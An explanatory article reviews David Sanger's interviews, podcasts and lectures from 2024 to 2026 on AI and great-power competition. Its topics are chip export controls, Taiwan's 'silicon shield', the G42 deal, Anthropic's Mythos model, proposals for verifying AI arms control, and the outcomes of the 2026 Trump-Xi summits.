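# David E. Sanger's interviews, podcasts and talks on AI and great-power competition

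## David Sanger and his 2024 interviews on New Cold Wars

David E. Sanger is an American journalist who covers the White House and national security for *The New York Times*. He joined the paper in 1982, reported from Japan for six years and moved to Washington in 1994. He has been on three reporting teams that won Pulitzer Prizes, according to the Wilson Center's *Navigating Geopolitical Tensions*. He also teaches national security at Harvard's Kennedy School.

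Sanger's books examine uses of American power that governments prefer not to discuss. *Confront and Conceal* (2012) covers Barack Obama's covert operations, including the Stuxnet cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear plants. *The Perfect Weapon* (2018) describes cyberattacks as a way for states to hurt a rival without starting a war. *New Cold Wars*, which he wrote with his researcher Mary K. Brooks, came out in April 2024. Two years later, he gave a talk with the same title at Dartmouth College.

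"I'm a news reporter, I'm not a columnist," Sanger told Preet Bharara, a former federal prosecutor, on the CAFE podcast *Stay Tuned*. As a reporter, he starts from what officials did and said and tries to explain why it worked or failed, rather than building a case for a policy. The distinction is less clear in his interviews, because hosts ask him what Washington ought to do and he usually answers.

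Three terms recur in this subject. Great-power competition is rivalry among the strongest states, here the United States, China and Russia, for military, economic and technological advantage. An AI arms race is a contest in which each state speeds up its AI work because it fears falling behind. Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, here advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

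### The thirty-year mistake

Sanger likes to begin with a boat trip in May 2002, when he followed George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin down the Neva River in St Petersburg. He told NPR's Mary Louise Kelly in Central Florida Public Media's *Technology and disinformation places U.S. in multiple cold wars, author argues* that the talk on board was about Russia joining the European Union and perhaps one day NATO. Washington believed that Russia and China would both want Western markets so badly that they would put territorial claims aside.

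In PBS's *David Sanger on “New Cold Wars” and the Return of Superpower Conflict* (2024), an *Amanpour and Company* interview with Walter Isaacson, Sanger described thirty years of self-delusion. As evidence on Russia, he noted that Putin said at Munich in 2007 that parts of the old Russian empire had to come back. Putin took Crimea in 2014, and Western governments needed a year to put sanctions together. Germany still agreed to a new gas pipeline with him in 2015. Sanger asked what Putin was supposed to conclude from that.

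The signs were harder to read on China. At Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, Sanger told the former British ambassador David Manning that the American officials who brought China into the World Trade Organization recalled no discussion of its future military strength. Xi Jinping revealed little before he took power. Sanger said that within weeks of taking power, Xi told his commanders to abandon Mao's policy of a small nuclear deterrent and build towards American and Russian numbers. Sanger considers the misreading of Xi a bigger intelligence failure than the error over Iraq's weapons.

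He also admits that he shared some of the optimism. He told Nick Schifrin of the PBS *NewsHour*, in the interview that Schifrin and Dodd published, that he believed Bill Clinton when Clinton told students in Beijing that the internet would set them free. In the Wilson Center's *China's Rise and Russia's Invasion*, he told John Milewski that the general error came from poor intelligence, wishful thinking and a habit of assuming that rivals weigh costs the way Americans do.

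Bharara objected to the word "mistake", saying that the United States is not at war with China and asking why decades of engagement should be called a failure. Sanger conceded that with China it has "not necessarily been a failure". He had already told Bharara that he blamed no president for trying, and at Chatham House he said that it had not been a terrible bet. He criticizes how long Washington held on to the bet despite mounting evidence against it. That claim is narrower and more defensible than "thirty years of delusion".

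### Is it a cold war?

Sanger says that in the first Cold War the United States faced a single adversary in a mostly military and largely nuclear contest. Each side could count the other's weapons and knew who would answer the red phone. Now the United States faces two nuclear-armed rivals, Russia and China, whose partnership American officials do not fully understand. China is also a major trading partner. Americans could have lived without the caviar and vodka they bought from the Soviets, but they depend on China for chips and other technology. Sanger sees the confrontation with Russia as both a military conflict and a disinformation war. He told Kelly that the contest with China is military and economic but "mostly technological".

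Latham and Leybold (2024), in E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, think Sanger should have dropped the name "New Cold Wars." They argue that ideology held the old blocs together, whereas China and Russia cooperate because both want to weaken Western dominance, and their ties to Iran and North Korea are similarly practical. In their view, a reader who thinks in blocs will miss how fluid these arrangements are. They add that Sanger gives too little weight to economic and technological competition, including AI. The *Times*'s reviewer was friendlier but reached a similar view of the title. In his review, reprinted in Business Standard as *Restoring a broken global order* (2024), he finds the world Sanger describes closer to earlier rivalries, in which interests mattered more than ideology and the rivals depended on one another.

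At Chatham House, six months before Latham and Leybold wrote, Sanger had answered academics who made this kind of complaint. He said the word "new" is in the title for that reason, and that "cold" is the only thing the two eras have in common. He wants to know whether the rivalry can stay cold.

If the two periods share only coldness, the first offers little guidance on how to conduct the second. Brooks made roughly this point in the Wilson Center interview, saying that anyone who looks to the old Cold War as a model will have little luck and that isolation and containment will not work. Yet Sanger keeps using the old vocabulary, such as a new era of containment and hardening iron curtains. The critics have a fair point about his language, but a weaker one about his analysis, which focuses on the differences between the two periods. He told Kelly, Bharara and Manning that technology is the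 main arena of the contest with China, though he tends to spend most of the conversation on Ukraine, Putin and nuclear weapons.

### Chips and the shield around Taiwan

In these interviews, AI comes up mainly in discussions of hardware. Developers need large numbers of very fast chips to train and run advanced AI systems. Few factories can make these chips, and they rely on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits. A government can therefore slow a rival's AI work by blocking sales of both the chips and the machines, without targeting the rival's software or researchers.

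Sanger praises the export controls more than any other Biden policy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *America's New Cold Wars, With David Sanger*, he told James Lindsay how much diplomacy it had taken to bring in the Netherlands and Japan. As proof that the controls hurt China, he said that Xi had spent about an hour complaining about them when he met Biden in California in November 2023. But whether they work depends on how soon Chinese firms can manage without the imports. Sanger expected the policy to make China pursue the same technologies harder than ever, and he thought the administration had gained less time than it believed.

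The controls reach much further than Sanger said. He told both Lindsay and Bharara that the rules cover chips with three-nanometre circuits, and to Lindsay he added "and below". In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted AI chips based on their computing performance, along with equipment for making advanced processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that the rules kept out of China, has seven-nanometre circuits.

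Sanger defended the controls to Isaacson as a way to create "a bit of time" for the United States to catch up. He presumably meant in manufacturing, since American companies already design the leading AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, leads in manufacturing and by Sanger's figure makes 95 percent of the world's most advanced chips. He told Lindsay that the administration projected that by 2030 American plants would produce 20 percent of the chips the country needs most, and only if every programme went flawlessly.

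He had made a related complaint at a Harvard Kennedy School forum on 9 April 2024, which Chae and Rem covered for the student newspaper in *‘New Cold Wars’*. Congress had voted $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, but much of the money had not gone out. He said Americans pass a law and consider the problem solved, while China plans its investment for this year and the next two. His fellow panellist Karen Donfried, a senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, supported export controls and called American work with Japan and the Netherlands "a real advantage". Graham Allison, another panellist and a former dean of the Kennedy School, said that 12 of 16 cases in which a rising power faced a ruling one had ended in war.

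The "silicon shield" is the idea that China will not invade Taiwan while its own economy needs what TSMC makes, since a war could stop production. In November 2022, Sanger called the chips "the greatest defense we have" in GZERO Media's *Taiwan's secret shield against Chinese invasion*. By 2024 he was less sure. He told Lindsay he still doubted that China would move against Taiwan while it needed TSMC, but said much of the reason for restraint would disappear once Chinese plants could match the Taiwanese ones, which he thought was a few years away.

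His preferred policies may bring it closer. Export controls push China to build what it can no longer buy. GZERO Media pointed out alongside his 2024 interview with Ian Bremmer that new American factories could also weaken the shield. Sanger still wanted the factories, and told Bremmer that they matter much more than aircraft carriers for long-term security.

Sanger himself raised a deeper problem with the silicon shield at the Wilson Center. The argument is that China will not attack because the economic cost would be too high, and Western governments reasoned the same way about Russian gas. He asked whether the shield is real or whether believing in it repeats the mistake made about Ukraine. He did not answer the question in these interviews. When he spoke to Lindsay, he still counted on the shield, at least for a while, but a reader persuaded by the first 150 pages of his book has reason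 to trust it less than he does.

### A company in Abu Dhabi

Sanger came closest to discussing AI as a prize in its own right when he talked to Isaacson about Microsoft's April 2024 investment of $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. He said the investment was really an attempt to box China out of the Middle East, and that the Biden administration had largely conceived it, although the government was not formally a party. Washington worried during the old Cold War about which countries would fall to communism, but he said the contest is now over who will control the key technologies of the coming decades.

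He returned to G42 at Chatham House and added that officials had worried a Chinese investment in the company might open a back door to American AI technology. He had called Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, who confirmed the government's role and told him that in emerging technology a country cannot be in both the Chinese and the American camp. Sanger's own emphasis shifted between the two conversations. In April he told Isaacson that the United States would need many more deals like this one. In June he discussed the deal alongside a Southeast Asian diplomat's plea, "Don't make us choose", and said he worried that Washington was forcing that choice while denying it in public.

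Both views can be right, since when a deal keeps a Chinese investor out of one company, every other government also learns that it may have to pick a supplier. Sanger did not say how Washington could get more such deals while leaving fewer partners resentful.

In May Sanger welcomed the first American-Chinese talks on AI safety, but in June he told a London audience that they had not gone very far.

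### Disinformation and cyber conflict

Sanger's remarks on disinformation have little to do with AI. He told Isaacson that Russian operatives had become subtler since the 2016 election. They now amplified things Americans had already written, a method that is harder to catch and benefits from the writers' free-speech protections. Chinese operators, long known for hacking, had begun to copy it. Sanger told Bremmer, in the main GZERO Media interview, that Russia and China had every incentive to act quietly during the 2024 election and would gain from coordinating.

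His worst case for that election didn't require advanced technology either. Ordinary ransomware, which locks up a victim's computers until someone pays, would hit voter registration systems in a few key states. An information campaign would then present the failure as proof of a rigged vote, and the real breakdown would give the conspiracy theory the element of truth it needed. He didn't mention AI-generated text, voices or pictures in any of these remarks, although this was the first presidential election since the release of ChatGPT.

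Some of what he described involves AI, though he did not use the word. He told Lindsay that China had combined facial recognition with phone tracking to build one of the most repressive states ever seen, and had exported the tools to other authoritarian governments. With Schifrin he discussed Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by applying machine learning to drone footage, though listeners would not have learned from the interview that it was an AI project. Sanger presented it as a way to put all the data about friendly and enemy forces on one screen, and said that the Pentagon was using the war in Ukraine to test it in battle.

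He spent far more time on cyber conflict. He told Kelly that Microsoft had spotted Russian attacks on Ukrainian government offices just before the 2022 invasion and warned the White House, and that Elon Musk's Starlink satellites had kept Ukraine connected after Russia disabled another network. Governments had come to depend on companies whose owners are not accountable to voters. He also volunteered that he had wrongly expected Russia to launch many more cyberattacks on the United States during the war. He now thinks Russia held back to avoid giving NATO a reason to enter.

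### How much of this concerned AI

In the seven interviews and talks with full transcripts, Schifrin's question about Project Maven was the only one from a host that touched on AI, and neither he nor Sanger used the term. Otherwise, Sanger brought up AI himself, usually to lead into a point about chips or China.

| Appearance | Date in 2024 | Host or moderator | AI in Sanger's remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
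| Harvard forum, in Chae and Rem | 9 April | Meghan O'Sullivan | None reported; he spoke about chip subsidies |
| Wilson Center | Shortly before 16 April | John Milewski | One item in a list of technologies |
| NPR, via Central Florida Public Media | 16 April | Mary Louise Kelly | None |
| *Amanpour and Company*, PBS | 18 April | Walter Isaacson | Chips for AI; the G42 deal |
| *NewsHour*, in Schifrin and Dodd | 29 April | Nick Schifrin | None by name; Project Maven |
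| *Stay Tuned*, CAFE | About the start of May | Preet Bharara | A clause on what advanced chips are for |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Second half of May | James Lindsay | One item in a list; the AI safety talks |
| Chatham House | 17 June | David Manning | The G42 deal; the AI safety talks |
| *GZERO World*, GZERO Media | Before the November election | Ian Bremmer | None in the published extracts |

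*Have We Entered Into a New Cold War Era?*, the notice for the 19 April programme on San Francisco station KQED, refers to technological threats in general and does not mention AI. The Council on Foreign Relations picked four highlights from the Lindsay interview for *The President's Inbox Recap* but left out the talks on AI safety.

Sanger's comments on AI concerned who could get the hardware and whose companies would supply it. He named no AI model and described only G42 as an AI company. The expensive and wasteful arms race he warned Lindsay about was a nuclear one, which he feared would follow when the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The only danger of AI itself that he raised was that someone might give it a role in commanding nuclear weapons.

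## Talks and television commentary on AI, 2025 and 2026

In his 2024 interviews, Sanger talked about AI mainly as a reason to care about chips. He said more about what governments might do with AI in a lecture at Dartmouth College on 30 April 2026, though only near the end. The college's Dickey Center for International Understanding hosted the lecture, and its director, Victoria Holt, moderated. About 80 people attended and another 100 watched online, according to *New York Times White House correspondent David Sanger said the U.S. must* (2026), a report in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth.

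Most of the lecture covered the same subjects as *New Cold Wars*. Sanger said the rivalry with China and Russia was intensifying and had taken on "a Cold War element". But he described cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as "mostly bilateral" rather than an alliance. Latham and Leybold had made a similar argument against the book's title in 2024. He complained that the Trump administration's stated aims in Iran changed from day to day. He also warned that small changes in Trump's wording on Taiwan could matter enormously to Beijing.

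He then said that governments' use of AI would "speed up the hacking process" and do the same for disinformation. He said the technology "scares the hell out of every government I know" but is "too irresistible for them not to go play with".

Those quotations are more reliable than the text around them. The Dartmouth describes governments' use of AI as "unregulated", but that word is the reporter's, as is the conclusion that cyber and information warfare will become faster and easier to scale up. The reporter also added "nuclear" in brackets to a quotation about Iran's surviving launchers. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so Sanger presumably meant missile launchers. The reporter's paraphrases on AI may also be inaccurate.

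### Why frightened governments go ahead

Sanger said that AI makes hacking and disinformation faster, and that governments are afraid of it but use it anyway. This sounds like part of an arms-race argument, but the newspaper does not report him explaining why governments use AI despite their fear.

An arms-race account would add that no government can be sure its rivals will abstain, and that a government that abstains alone ends up worse off than if it had gone ahead with the rest. Every government then proceeds, including those that would have preferred that none did. Both claims are a reconstruction, and Sanger may have meant something simpler.

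Others have made the claim about distrust explicitly. In July, the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published a paper arguing that China would gain from any AI treaty because Americans would more or less obey it while the Communist Party made sure Chinese developers did not (NIPP, 2026). The paper compares this with German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. It adds that China benefits from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in AI models and hardware. Before Xi's planned visit to Washington in September, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described two governments that each saw the other as the problem. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* feared that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

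The NIPP argument that China would cheat on any agreement it signed is strongest against a treaty that nobody can check. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty that let each side inspect the other. AI is harder to inspect than a missile, but that supports only the narrower objection that an AI treaty would be hard to verify.

However, the word "irresistible" suggests that governments want AI for what it can do, whatever their rivals are doing, so distrust may not be the main obstacle. A spy agency that can break into more networks with AI would be tempted to use it even if every other country had given it up.

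Game theorists distinguish an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each side would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same, so good inspections might be enough to stop the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the others choose, even though all would be better off if everyone held back, so inspections have to come with penalties. Sanger's wording fits the prisoner's dilemma better, which makes his remark more pessimistic than the usual complaint about mistrust.

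"Every government I know" is a reporter's impression of his sources, which outsiders can't check, but the timing makes it believable. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that it limited to select customers because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws (Fortune, 2026). A news report excerpted in AllSides' *Anthropic's New A.I. Model Sets Off Global Alarms* (2026) described a "global scramble" in response. All 11 organizations that Anthropic named as partners in defending against such attacks were American, so governments elsewhere had reason to fear going without the model as well as being attacked with it. Fear of going without a technology is a reason to acquire it, so fear doesn't necessarily conflict with temptation, though Sanger's "and yet" implies that it does.

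Governments have done more than race. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and that the White House said it would meet by November. An agreement to meet does not restrain either country, and Sanger had said in 2024 that the first such talks had not gone very far. Still, governments that are unable to leave a technology alone can be willing to discuss limits on it.

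Sanger closed the lecture by saying that the "only way out" was the "combined power of us and our allies". He was speaking about lost trust in the United States, and it is unclear whether he also meant this as an answer to AI. Allies could share warnings of attacks and pool their defences, but they could not remove the temptation he had just described, since he said they feel it too.

### Has AI sped up hacking and disinformation?

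The AI-assisted hacking Sanger described had already begun. In an article featured by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie mention Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese attackers had used its Claude model to launch widespread cyberattacks. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a state-sponsored group. The campaign is evidence that a state has used AI for hacking, but it doesn't show how much time AI saved.

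Anthropic said that its Mythos model surpassed human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws, although some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy, according to Fortune. If attackers can find flaws faster, defenders have less time to fix them, and delaying a security update becomes riskier.

A disinformation campaign has to produce false or misleading material, get it in front of people and change what they think or do. AI makes the writing faster, but it is less certain that the material influences people, since more messages have no effect if people ignore or disbelieve them.

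Some methods, such as forging a video or flooding a debate with fake accounts, do not depend on winning an argument. AI could also help with both parts of Sanger's worst case for the 2024 election, the ransomware and the false story of fraud built on it. The Dartmouth reports no example from him of AI speeding up a disinformation campaign, so his warning about disinformation remains a plausible forecast.

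### A sentence from Beijing and a lesson on chip factories

The published record of Sanger's appearances outside the *Times*'s own podcasts in 2025 and 2026 contains little on AI. His lecture at George Washington University in March 2025 was about Trump and the alliances, and GW Today's *David Sanger Discusses Trump's Impact on U.S. Foreign Policy* (2025) reports no remarks on AI. At the Munich Security Conference in 2026, he moderated a discussion of technology and defence whose panellists included Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to a notice from WWSG (2026), a speakers' agency.

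Sanger, a political and national security analyst for CNN, mentioned AI in one sentence of a television interview on 14 May 2026. He spoke to the anchor Erica Hill from Beijing, just after Trump and Xi had exchanged toasts at a state banquet. The transcript, CNN's *Trump Speaks at State Dinner in China; President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), is mostly about Taiwan, the war with Iran and Trump's deference to Xi. Sanger recalled that the Biden administration had annoyed the Chinese by constantly calling the relationship competitive, a word that he thought "if anything, understates it". "We are competing with China on A.I.," he said, and went on to military buildups and trade.

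He illustrated the point with two embargoes, China's on critical minerals and the United States' on semiconductors. In 2024 he had presented the chip controls mainly as American pressure on China, but here he described each side as having something the other needed. Sanger added that Xi preferred to talk about partnership, and he presented the choice as one between seeing a new Cold War and a partnership. Two weeks earlier he had said that every government he knew feared AI, which would give two rivals a reason to cooperate while they competed. He did not mention this fear to Hill.

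In May 2025, Sanger spoke at a workshop for local journalists at the Council on Foreign Relations, where the council's president, Michael Froman, interviewed him. No one mentions AI in the transcript, CFR's *A Conversation with David E. Sanger* (2025), and Sanger described Taiwan's advanced chips as the ones that go into an iPhone. TSMC, which makes those chips, also makes the leading AI chips, so his remarks about factories apply to AI chips too.

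Sanger had told Bremmer in 2024 that chip factories matter more than aircraft carriers, and he now compared their costs. He said the newest carrier, the *Gerald R. Ford*, had cost about $15 billion, while a highly advanced chip factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and companies build them in pairs. He thought Congress would pay for ten more carriers, which he called "big sitting ducks", but almost certainly not for ten factories.

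The comparison understates how far public money should go on chips, because the Navy pays for the whole ship, while a chipmaker covers most of the cost of its own plant and then sells what the plant makes. Money is not the only problem. Sanger estimated that Intel's federally supported plant in New Albany, Ohio, was already three or four years late. He also worried that cuts to university research would hurt the United States in its competition with China, particularly in semiconductors. Asked what kept him up at night, he answered that "our greatest adversary right now is us".

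Froman also asked what to expect from Trump's trip to the Gulf, which was just beginning. Sanger said that the president had built the trip around deals rather than a vision of foreign policy. Sanger did not mention AI. Within days, Trump announced in Abu Dhabi a huge AI data-centre campus that G42 would build. A year earlier, Sanger had described G42's deal with Microsoft as a way to keep China out of the region.

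## The Daily podcast on AI and the May 2026 Trump-Xi summit

*The Daily*, the *New York Times*'s news podcast, published an interview that Sanger had recorded in his Beijing hotel a day before he appeared on CNN from the city. The 26-minute episode, *Two Superpowers Across the Table* (2026), previews the meeting between Trump and Xi. Most of it concerns trade, nuclear weapons, Taiwan and the war with Iran. Only a few minutes cover AI, but they appear to be Sanger's fullest account of the subject in an interview.

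The host, Rachel Abrams, brought up AI, saying it felt "really front of mind", though Metacast's machine transcript does not label the speakers and a reader could mistake the remark for Sanger's. *The Daily* turned to other reporters for its AI episodes that spring. Vivian Wang, a correspondent in Beijing, was the guest on *Is China Winning the A.I. Race?* (2026) two days earlier. Sheera Frenkel discussed military AI in *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* in March, and Tripp Mickle was the guest on 4 June.

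Abrams first raised AI while discussing Taiwan, suggesting that the island's AI chips alone should make Trump care about it. Sanger agreed that the United States needs what TSMC makes and that most of the company's plants are still in Taiwan. But he said this "could play both ways", because Xi might guarantee Trump his chips if Trump stopped caring about the rest of the island. In 2024 Sanger had treated the chips as a reason for China to hold back, whereas in this scenario they give Washington a reason to do so. He was speculating, and cited no official who expected such an offer.

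Trump would have good reason to refuse. Sanger had recalled a few minutes earlier that China made Trump retreat on tariffs by cutting off rare earths and magnets. If Beijing controlled Taiwan's factories, it could cut off AI chips too, despite its guarantee.

### Arms control for something hard to count

Abrams asked whether the two leaders would do anything about AI. Sanger said such discussions are usually "pretty limited and pretty superficial". During the Biden years, he said, it took months to negotiate a line or two in which the United States and China agreed never to let AI direct their nuclear weapons.

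His timing is about right. Officials from the two countries held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Biden and Xi made the nuclear statement in Lima that November. The statement is narrower than Sanger's version. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A military could keep that promise and still use AI to interpret radar, filter warnings and propose targets. The person making the decision might then know little about an attack beyond the software's output.

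Sanger said the idea had been to build on this with an understanding that AI should not make life-and-death decisions in autonomous weapons. In an August *Times* article, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, Sanger, Volz and colleagues (2026) report that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have already spent billions on AI, partly to develop weapons that need less human control.

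Sanger then said AI needs a new form of arms control, meaning agreements between rivals that limit weapons or their use, usually with some way to check compliance. His reason was that these are not weapons "that you can easily inspect or count or keep control of". That would leave mostly codes of conduct, which are promises about how a technology will be used that don't involve counting or inspecting it. He expected these to be very hard to enforce.

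The same question came up in *Trump-Xi + Mutually Assured Disruption + Boeing, Beef, and Beans*, a CFR podcast about the summit, and Sebastian Mallaby said there was a debate about it within the council.

The nuclear comparison is less discouraging than Sanger made it sound, because the early treaties could not count everything either. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could see, but did not limit warheads. The negotiators were using launchers as a proxy for the forces that worried them. This worked until each side fitted several warheads to a missile, which made the launcher count a less and less accurate measure of its force.

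Chips could stand in for AI, since few factories can make the advanced ones. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes many thousands of these chips. They sit in large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph.

Several 2025 proposals start from this fact. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues describe six ways to check what a large data centre is doing. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would cap the computing used in training. Any cluster more powerful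 than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move to a monitored site.

Checking where a chip is would be simpler. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. For example, a trusted server could send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This could expose a smuggled chip, but it wouldn't show what the chip is computing.

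With enough access, inspectors might detect a large undeclared data centre, missing chips or a training run above an agreed size. They would have much more trouble finding small clusters, or chips that a government had hidden before the count began. Better training methods also let developers get the same ability from less computing, so a cap that worked one year could be too loose the next. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to projects using thousands of high-end chips, and say that much of the technology it relies on still has to be built or stress-tested.

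Even a perfect count of chips would not be enough to verify the agreements Sanger had in mind. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a copy of the model fits on ordinary storage drives. A model that finds flaws in software does much the same work whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. An inspector at a data centre also could not tell whether AI has a role in launching nuclear missiles, because that would mean examining command systems that neither government would open to the other. Sanger is right that agreements about use would mostly be codes of conduct, but he is too pessimistic about agreements on the size of training runs, because chips can be counted.

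### Mythos and the change in Washington

Abrams then asked whether each country had an interest in putting guardrails around the other. Sanger thought the need should be obvious to both. But he said the Trump administration had taken office believing that the country that left its industry unrestricted would win the race. That attitude had changed "just in recent weeks" because of Anthropic's model Mythos.

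The record supports him on both points. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety testing on the first day of his second term, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The White House's July 2025 action plan treated AI as a race, primarily with China, and favoured a hands-off policy towards companies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. After Mythos appeared, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120. On 2 June, three weeks after the podcast, the administration issued an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". A podcast episode from CSIS, a Washington think tank, makes the same connection as Sanger in its title, *Trump Signs Mythos-Inspired Executive Order After Delay*.

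Sanger may have overstated how ready Mythos was for use as a weapon. He told Abrams that it could find weaknesses in the code of utility grids "almost instantly" and then "order up an attack". Three months later, according to his own newspaper, the government was still testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to reach the system, get past its other defences and avoid detection. Sanger also said the model could help defenders. Senior officials at the National Security Agency later made the same argument, saying that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems.

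The August article, on which Sanger is the first of four named reporters, also shows that the government's shift toward caution was not straightforward. The administration briefly cut off foreigners' access to Mythos, including for some of the people who had built it, and then restored it. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to disregard the order for the time being. A recently departed senior official said that shutting down Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". The same fear of going without the technology may also have influenced the governments Sanger described at Dartmouth.

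By August the administration was telling the leading AI companies that it would review new models before release to see whether they could help someone make biological weapons, or break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. As Sanger and colleagues point out, the review exempts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The best of these are Chinese, so the administration gained more control over American companies but not over the Chinese models that worried Sanger.

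### When China might catch up

Sanger told Abrams that the Chinese were also worried about Mythos but were presumably working on something similar. He thought they were "six months, eight months, maybe a year away" from having their own, but gave no source for the estimate. Counted from the episode's publication on 13 May, the estimate gives a date between mid-November 2026 and mid-May 2027. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so this implies a gap of about seven to thirteen months between the two countries.

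On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described another American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as matching the capabilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had announced only a month earlier.

A later estimate is closest to the short end of Sanger's range. In September, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally put the leading American models about six months ahead of China's. Six months from April is October, about a month before Sanger's earliest date.

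That estimate describes the leading models in general, so it does not show that China has matched Mythos. An average lag may not hold for hacking ability or for any particular model. The lag could also be shorter than estimated, since China's security services may have models that no outsider has tested. On this evidence, Sanger's six months looks more accurate than his "maybe a year", but a direct comparison could still prove the longer figure right.

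### What the leaders agreed

Sanger wondered whether Trump and Xi would discuss AI at all in Beijing, or be willing to have their aides discuss it. He added that many American experts on China thought the war in the Middle East had left the administration's top officials distracted and a bit unprepared.

The May summit produced little. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* discusses newly announced consultation channels and calls their promise uncertain. One contributor, the sociologist Junmin Wang, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

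Xi's visit to Washington in September achieved more, although the two governments were already in several disputes over AI. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) lists American limits on chip sales and an accusation that China was copying American models by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. China denied the accusation. The two governments also had not settled how to stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

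The visit produced a partial answer to that last question. Besides the dialogue on AI, the two countries agreed to a communication channel for AI incidents, which some people likened to the Cold War's red telephone. Berkowitz notes that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, but it found no major breakthrough in the visit as a whole.

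Sanger had not raised the idea of a hotline with Abrams. His objection to AI arms control doesn't apply to one, because a hotline limits nothing and so needs no inspection. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit long-range missiles. A call could help if an AI system did damage that its owners had not intended. But the government receiving the call would have to believe the explanation, and a state caught in a deliberate attack would have good reason to claim it was an accident.

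Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that they were friendly but that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance, reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. The phrase "minimum guardrails" is weak evidence of a real limit unless the governments say what they have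 promised to do.

Sanger underestimated the leaders' willingness to have their officials work on AI. He was right about the substance, since the clearest results by late November were arrangements for talks.

### One race or two

The title of a commentary in UnHerd, *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026), contradicts the assumption behind all this talk of leads and lags, that both countries are in the same race. The usual argument for separate races is that the leading American companies want to build the most capable model possible, while Beijing cares more about getting AI into ordinary use. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for instance, set targets for how widely the country should adopt AI applications. If this argument is right, a six-month lead in the best models is a lead only in the American race, and the case for a mutual slowdown is weaker. Rapley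 imagines Trump asking Xi for such a slowdown and Xi telling him to deal with his own runaway AI.

Sanger is less committed to the idea of an AI race than he first appears. He said the Trump administration believed that one country would win. The statement that both countries are "in this race to win the AI battle" may well be Abrams's, because the transcript does not label its speakers and the statement leads directly into one of her questions. But Sanger also said that the deeper contest was over who would be the dominant technological power, which implies that both countries want the same thing.

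His argument about Mythos does not depend on that, because a tool for breaking into networks is useful to a government whether it hopes to build a superhuman machine or automate its factories. Sanger and colleagues recall that Chinese hackers got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids during the Biden administration, in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. China wanted that access before Mythos existed. The objection applies more to the assumption that China must be hurrying to copy every American advance, because a country that mainly wants AI to be widely used may be content to stay a few months behind and pay less.
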